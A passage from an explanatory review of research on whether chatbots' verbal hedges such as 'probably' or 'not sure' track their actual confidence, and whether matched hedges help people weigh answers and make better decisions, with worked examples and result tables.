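Tao and colleagues also trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, to hedge without being asked. They sampled ten answers to each of 200 questions to estimate how unsure the model was, then tuned it on sentences that expressed the same degree of doubt. With an ordinary prompt, the AUC of its wording rose from 0.50 to 0.73 on a different set of questions, but only from 0.48 to 0.58 on new questions from SimpleQA. Training can therefore change flat wording, at least in part.

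Both studies interpret hedges as a human reader would. A model could still use hedges reliably but with its own meanings, for example by writing "perhaps" whenever its confidence is about 0.9. Liu and Cohan (2026) tested this in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* They asked 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, to answer questions from 11 datasets and to hedge when uncertain. For each hedge, they calculated the model's average confidence in the sentences containing it, again based on how consistently the model repeated the claim.

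Within one dataset, these averages predicted a model's confidence in new sentences with an average error of 0.08 to 0.16. When the averages came from a different dataset, the error rose to between 0.12 and 0.29, and for GPT-5 it rose from 0.11 to 0.26. A model may use "it is likely" when its confidence is 0.9 on one subject and 0.65 on another. For several models, the same hedge went with higher confidence on datasets where the model was more accurate, so the phrase partly reflected how easy the questions were.

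The models also made little distinction between different hedges. Within a dataset, the averages for different phrases typically varied by only 8% of their mean for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and by 29% for Llama 3.1 8B, the most varied model. Low variation can make a model look consistent, because when every phrase has nearly the same average, the averages carry over easily from one dataset to another. This may be why Gemini 3.1 Pro had one of the smallest errors across datasets.

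Most models ranked their phrases in a similar order across datasets, but largely because of the difference between hedging and not hedging. When Liu and Cohan left out sentences without a hedge, the rank correlation fell from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B and from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The correlation for one small model, Qwen3-1.7B, barely changed, from 0.77 to 0.78.

Liu and Cohan also tried a prompt that tells the model it is good at sensing its own uncertainty. Earlier research had found that this brings a model's hedges closer to what human readers take them to mean. In the four models they tried it on, the prompt made the differences between hedges even smaller, and the variation for Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 22% to 15%. So for many current models, whether the chatbot hedges is more informative than which hedge it uses, and "probably" and "possibly" from the same chatbot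 may reflect almost the same confidence.

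## Do hedges matched to accuracy lead people to give answers the right weight?

Developers could probably get chatbots to hedge more faithfully than they do now, as Tao and colleagues did to some extent with a small model. Matched hedges, whose strength follows the model's actual chance of being right, would benefit readers only if they led people to rely less on wrong answers and as much as before on right ones, and so to make better decisions. A hedge that equally lowers reliance on right and wrong answers fails this test, even if it makes people more careful.

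The right weight for an answer also depends on what the reader already believes. Suppose a reader is 60% sure that the answer to a yes-or-no question is yes, and a chatbot answers no. If the chatbot is 80% likely to be right, and its mistakes are independent of the reader's, the odds in favour of no are 0.8/0.2 × 0.4/0.6, or about 2.7 to 1, and the reader should switch. If the chatbot is only 55% likely to be right, the odds are about 0.8 to 1, and the reader should stay with yes, though an unhedged "no" would look the same in both cases.

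### Matching the wording to model confidence

In their second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues gave people explanations worded as "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure", regardless of the model's own confidence. They then used the ratings to estimate what matched hedges would do. Their rule picks the wording from the model's confidence p, using two thresholds:

$$\text{wording} = \begin{cases}\text{not sure} & \text{if } p \le \theta_1\\ \text{somewhat sure} & \text{if } \theta_1 < p \le \theta_2\\ \text{sure} & \text{if } p > \theta_2\end{cases}$$

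The thresholds were 0.65 and 0.75 for GPT-3.5, so an answer with a confidence of 0.46 should open with "I am not sure" and one with 0.80 should open with "I am sure". They were 0.50 and 0.70 for PaLM2, and 0.50 and 0.60 for GPT-4o mini. The researchers had picked questions across the whole range of confidence, so under this rule roughly half of the answers from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o mini would open with "I am not sure".

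The researchers simulated a chatbot that followed this rule instead of having participants use one. They kept only the ratings of answers whose wording happened to fit the rule. For the answer with a confidence of 0.46, they would keep only the ratings of people who saw "not sure". Each question had appeared about equally often with each wording, so about a third of the ratings remained, or about 13 per person.

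| | GPT-3.5 | PaLM2 | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECE, ordinary explanations | 0.264 | 0.291 | 0.165 |
| ECE, matched wording | 0.150 | 0.225 | 0.111 |
| AUC, ordinary explanations | 0.589 | 0.602 | 0.592 |
| AUC, matched wording | 0.694 | 0.652 | 0.689 |
| AUC of model confidence | 0.751 | 0.746 | 0.781 |

Both measures improved for all three models. The evidence for a higher AUC was strong for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o mini (Bayes factors above 100) and moderate for PaLM2 (6.48). In a further experiment with 81 people, GPT-3.5 and PaLM2 rewrote their ordinary explanations to sound more or less sure. The results were similar, with AUCs of 0.678 and 0.689.

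The researchers chose the thresholds by trying a grid of values and keeping the pair that gave the best combination of ECE and AUC on these same ratings. Such a search tends to make the result look better than it is because it also fits chance patterns in the data, and they don't describe checking the thresholds on separate ratings. Averaged over every pair they tried for GPT-3.5, including unsuitable ones, the AUC was 0.649 and the ECE was 0.203, so a little over half of each improvement remains without tuning.

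The table also compares different groups of people, who read different explanations. The ratings that the researchers discarded allow a closer comparison. In the second experiment as a whole, the wording was unrelated to the model's confidence, and participants' average AUC was only a little above 0.5. On the answers whose wording happened to match the model's confidence, the same people separated right answers from wrong ones better, with AUCs of 0.65 to 0.69.

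The improvement occurs because people gave lower ratings to answers worded as "not sure". When the wording follows the model's confidence, the ratings do too, and that confidence separates right from wrong answers moderately well. Readers can take a hedge at face value without understanding the explanation any better.

The simulation could understate the effect, because participants could not learn that the hedges meant anything, whereas people who played 50 rounds with a well-calibrated Marvin did. It could also overstate the effect, because people might interpret "not sure" differently if a chatbot said it half the time. "Pretty sure" meant less to players when it came from an agent that usually sounded certain.

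Better ratings did not lead to better decisions. Participants in the multiple-choice experiments, unlike those in the trivia experiment, also chose an answer themselves, and they were right no more often when the wording matched. Steyvers and colleagues explain that people could recognise doubtful answers but didn't know enough to find better ones.

### Something better to fall back on

Suppose a chatbot answers 100 questions and gets 70 right. It hedges on 30 answers, 12 of which are right, so 58 of the 70 unhedged answers are right. The hedges are informative because 83% of the unhedged answers are right, compared with 40% of the hedged ones. A reader who rated answers by the hedge alone would have an AUC of 0.71, not far below the AUC of GPT-3.5's model confidence.

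A user follows the unhedged answers and replaces the 30 hedged ones with their own. If the user is right on half of those 30 questions, the total is 58 + 15 = 73 correct answers, compared with 70 for following everything. If the user is right on only 35% of them, the total falls to 68.5. The user breaks even at 40%, the share of hedged answers that are right.

The table adds a user who looks up the hedged questions and gets 90% of them right. The last column shows what would happen if the chatbot placed its 30 hedges at random, so that 21 of the hedged answers were right.

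| User's accuracy on the hedged questions | Follows every answer | Replaces hedged answers, informative hedges | Replaces hedged answers, random hedges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35% | 70 | 68.5 | 59.5 |
| 50% | 70 | 73 | 64 |
| 90% (looks them up) | 70 | 85 | 76 |

Participants in the multiple-choice experiments were probably like the user in the first row, so they would have gained nothing by acting on a hedge more often.

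The user who looks up the hedged answers gains the most. Checking those 30 answers uncovers 18 errors if the hedges are informative and nine if they are random. Looking up all 100 questions at the same success rate would get 90 right, so looking up only the 30 hedged ones, when the hedges are informative, brings three quarters of the benefit with 30% of the lookups.

A hedge matched to accuracy can still help a user who has no knowledge and no time to search, if the decision includes a safe option. Suppose a doctor asks a model for a diagnosis and the model names condition A. A targeted treatment gains 10 points if the patient has A and loses 10 if not, while a broader treatment gains 5 either way. The targeted treatment is the better choice only if the chance of A is above 75%.

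For half of the patients, the model's diagnosis is 90% likely to be right, and for the other half it is 60% likely. If every diagnosis sounds the same, the doctor averages 5 points with either treatment. If each diagnosis comes with its probability, the doctor can use the targeted treatment for the first half (8 points on average) and the broader one for the rest (5 points), for an average of 6.5. The doctor does better without knowing anything about A. Participants in the multiple-choice experiments had no such option, because they had to pick one of four answers.

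### Training a model on its readers' forecasts

Band, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, built a training method around the decisions people make after reading a model's text. They call a model linguistically calibrated if its readers make calibrated forecasts. For instance, a doctor reads a clinical note that a model wrote and puts the chance that the patient has condition B at 80%. The model is calibrated for this doctor if forecasts like this come true 80% of the time.

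Under this definition, only the reader's conclusion from "fairly sure" matters, not whether the phrase has an agreed meaning. This avoids much of the trouble with vague hedges, but a model calibrated for one reader may not be calibrated for another who interprets the same words differently.

To train a model, the researchers first ask it to write many paragraphs in response to the same request, such as one for a paragraph about a given subject. Another language model merges them into one paragraph, stating its confidence in each claim according to how often the claim appeared. If 90% of the paragraphs name the band Alt-J and 5% name Blur, the merging model might write that the answer is very probably Alt-J. The researchers then train the original model on these merged paragraphs, so that it learns to express confidence in this way itself.

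The second step uses reinforcement learning, as RLHF does, but the reward comes from a forecast instead of an evaluator's preference. A reader sees the paragraph z and a related question x, then gives a probability to each possible answer. The reward is the logarithm of the probability that the reader gave to the correct answer y:

$$R = \log f(x, z)_y$$

This reward is highest on average when the reader's probabilities equal the true ones. Suppose a question has two possible answers and the evidence makes one of them 60% likely. A paragraph that leaves the reader 60% confident in that answer gets an average reward of 0.6 × log 0.6 + 0.4 × log 0.4, or −0.67. A paragraph that leaves the reader 95% confident averages −1.23, because the reward for a confident error is so low. An overcautious paragraph that leaves the reader 50% confident averages −0.69.

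Band and colleagues applied this method to Llama 2 7B, a small model from Meta, and compared it with versions of the model that had been strongly trained for factual accuracy. Both people and language models read the resulting text and made forecasts from it. Forecasts based on text from the model trained with this method were about as accurate as those based on the comparison models' text, and significantly better calibrated. The improvement carried over to scientific and biomedical questions and to writing biographies, which the model had not been trained on.

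These results partly meet the test, since readers' confidence came closer to the truth and their accuracy did not fall. The link to better decisions rests on a mathematical argument. A person with calibrated forecasts can correctly work out the expected loss from each action and choose the action that minimizes it, like the doctor with two treatments. The argument assumes that people choose this way, and the gain depends on which actions are available.

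### When people see a model's doubt

Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, tested how people use displays of a model's uncertainty. In their experiment, 192 people in the United States each answered eight hard yes-or-no medical questions with replies from GPT-4o mini, half of which were wrong. Nearly all the participants had university degrees, and none worked in medicine. They could open links in the replies or use a search panel on the same screen.

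One group saw only the answers. A second group also saw one uncertainty percentage for the whole answer. A third saw a diagram that split the answer into a main claim and the points for and against it, each with its own percentage. A fourth saw each word shaded red, with darker shading for words the model had given a lower probability.

| What participants saw | Agreed with right replies | Agreed with wrong replies | Final answers correct | Confidence in own answer (1–5) |
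|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reply only | 82.7% | 51.7% | 65.7% | 4.25 |
| Percentage for the whole answer | 76.6% | 55.1% | 61.7% | 4.09 |
| Diagram of the reasoning | 82.0% | 51.9% | 64.6% | 3.96 |
| Shading of single words | 88.6% | 57.3% | 64.8% | 4.16 |

None of the displays passed the test. Shading raised agreement with right and wrong replies by about 6 points each, a statistically significant rise overall. The single percentage lowered agreement with right replies and raised it slightly with wrong ones, though these changes could be due to chance. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups.

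People checked less when they saw the diagram. They clicked a link on 31.8% of questions, compared with 55.7% for those who saw only the reply, and searched the web on 24.7%, compared with 34.2%. One participant who saw the diagram explained that the tool seemed "to summarize all key information". But people who saw it searched and clicked roughly twice as often when the reply was wrong as when it was right, while those who saw only the reply showed no significant difference.

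The diagram may have helped people check the replies that needed it, which would explain why they checked less without becoming less accurate. Or checking may have done little good in the first place. The questions were hard, and one participant who reported careful searching and great confidence got only half of them right.

This experiment provides little evidence about matched hedges, because the researchers did not check whether the uncertainty scores tracked accuracy. They wanted displays like those current systems could offer, and they warn that models' own estimates are often too confident. They also chose questions to balance right and wrong replies, as well as high and low uncertainty. If high and low uncertainty were equally common among right and wrong replies, the scores would have given almost no information about which replies were right. Some participants noticed that the chatbot's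 stated certainty "did not always match the quality of its answers".

Shading words by their probability can also mislead, because a word can have a low probability when the model could have put the same fact in several ways, which is no reason to doubt the fact. *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment by Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues that highlighted the pieces of code a programmer was likely to need to edit. Programmers finished their tasks faster with the highlights, possibly because they showed what needed to change.

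Warren and colleagues ran a much larger experiment in June 2025, with 5,151 adults in the United States who use AI at least once a month. Each person saw one screenshot of a chatbot giving a right or wrong answer to a question about caring for a snake plant, the acceleration of a block or the dose of a blood-pressure drug. Most people also saw a sign of high or low confidence, such as a label, a percentage (85% or 30%) or a sentence like "Plant experts agree". The rest saw only source icons or no sign.

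On a scale from 1 to 5, people rated answers with a high-confidence sign as slightly more accurate than answers with a low-confidence sign (3.77 against 3.62). They rated right answers above wrong ones by the same margin. The researchers put both signs on both right and wrong answers, so the signs were not matched to accuracy. But the effect of the signs did not differ significantly between right and wrong answers, so the effect of matched signs can be estimated. They would have doubled the gap in ratings from about 0.15 to about 0.3 points, while signs that were always misleading would have closed it.

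Even 0.3 points is small, about a third of the typical spread in people's ratings. People judged a single screenshot and had no decision to make, so they may have had little reason to pay attention to the sign.

People may also have disagreed about what the signs meant. Warren and colleagues had earlier interviewed eight chatbot users aged 16 to 29. Some took "85% confident" to mean an 85% chance that the answer was right. Others took it to mean that 85% of the answer was accurate or came from its source. One thought high confidence meant the system had already checked the answer, and said, "So I wouldn't need to do that". Several switched between meanings during the interview. Someone who thinks the system has already checked an answer will check it less than someone who expects 15 errors in every 100 such answers.

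Xu, Song and Lee had 156 people play Codenames, a word-guessing game, with advice from a simulated assistant that expressed low, medium or high uncertainty in words. Trust, satisfaction and performance were highest with medium uncertainty, whether or not the assistant was accurate.

That result fits poorly with the idea of matching, which implies that an accurate assistant should do better with a sure tone and an inaccurate one with a doubtful tone. But the experiment compared separate groups, each with its own level of uncertainty, so it is better evidence about an assistant's general tone than about hedges on particular answers. Players did notice that the same level of uncertainty felt different when the accuracy changed, and Xu and colleagues advise developers to put accuracy first, especially for hard tasks.

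A six-person pilot study by Sohn, Hong and Park came closest to the ideal pattern. Stated doubt made participants less likely to adopt an answer when its citations did not match its claims, and had little effect when they did. The citations gave participants a second clue to compare with the hedge, but the sample is too small to support any conclusion.

A direct test of matching would give one group a chatbot whose hedges follow model confidence and another group a chatbot that hedges equally often but at random. Any difference in the groups' decisions would then come from where the hedges fell. In the worked example, a user who is right half the time would get 73 answers right with the first chatbot and 64 with the second. Villavicencio and colleagues, Warren and colleagues, and Xu and colleagues did not make this comparison. Steyvers and colleagues' data allow it, but only for people who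 never used a chatbot with reliable hedges.

### Objections to hedging

If a cautious chatbot hedged on nearly everything, people might stop noticing the hedges. This already seems to happen to some extent, since users in the conversations Biswas and Lin studied questioned hedged answers only slightly more often than other answers.

A reward like the one Band and colleagues used discourages blanket hedging. Suppose a model's answers are 90% likely to be right on half of its two-option questions and 50% likely on the other half. If it leads the reader to be 70% confident in every answer, the forecasts are perfectly calibrated, since 70% of the answers are right, but the average reward is −0.61. If it leads the reader to be 90% and 50% confident on the matching questions, the average reward is −0.51. The ECE is zero in both cases, so developers who tuned hedges for calibration alone could end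 up with a chatbot that expresses the same mild doubt about every answer.

As chatbots become more accurate, even good hedges fall mostly on correct answers. Suppose a chatbot gets 95 of 100 answers right and hedges on ten, including three of its five errors. These hedges separate right answers from wrong ones slightly better than those in the worked example (an AUC of 0.76 against 0.71), yet seven of the ten hedged answers are right. A user who rejected the hedged answers would gain accuracy only if their own answers were right more than 70% of the time. People who noticed this might reasonably learn to ignore the hedges.

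The hedges would still be useful to someone willing to check. On average, checking twenty hedged answers would find six errors, while checking twenty answers at random would find one. So when an accurate chatbot says "I'm not sure", the sensible response is to look the answer up if it matters, not to reject it.

People sometimes reject correct answers because of a hedge. Warren and colleagues cite an experiment by Jessica Bo and colleagues (2025) in which highlighting the uncertain parts of an answer reduced overreliance but also made people more likely to reject correct answers. The impersonal hedges on medical answers had the same effect.

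The people Warren and colleagues interviewed found low confidence in a right answer confusing but acceptable, and high confidence in a wrong one a serious failure. One said they would "probably not use AI again" after such an error. Warren and colleagues therefore suggest leaning towards caution. That makes sense when a mistake could do serious harm, as with the dose of a drug. For a question about house plants, people who often discarded good advice because it was hedged could lose more than they gained.

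Hedges might also make a chatbot seem more honest than it is. One interviewee saw a low-confidence label as a sign that the company was at least trying to be open. According to Warren and colleagues, Hyo Jin Do and colleagues found that an answer was easier to check, and people trusted it more, when its parts were highlighted by how factual they were. In the experiment by Villavicencio and colleagues, shading meant to show doubt also raised agreement with wrong replies.

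The risk is greatest for answers without a hedge. In the worked example, the chatbot is right 70% of the time overall but 83% of the time when it doesn't hedge, so readers who learn this can trust its unhedged answers more. If the hedges were placed at random, only 70% of the unhedged answers would be right, and readers who assumed the hedges were matched to accuracy and expected 83% would overestimate the answers' accuracy by 13 points.

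The random hedges in the medical experiment did not seem to make the replies without hedges more persuasive, at least over eight questions. This is mildly reassuring, but people who used a chatbot for months might come to read more into a missing hedge.

An error may damage trust more when the answer has no hedge. Warren and colleagues told participants whether the chatbot had been right and asked them to rate their trust again. Trust rose by 0.45 points on average after right answers and fell by 1.42 after wrong ones. Averaged over right and wrong answers, trust fell by 0.57 points for people who had seen a high-confidence sign and by 0.41 for those who had seen a low-confidence one.

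Some of the larger fall is to be expected, because people had trusted the confident answers slightly more before they learned the truth. Each person saw only one answer, so the experiment also can't show whether a confident error does lasting damage. Early overconfidence did have lasting effects in the longer game with Marvin and in the experiment by Shehzaad Dhuliawala and colleagues.
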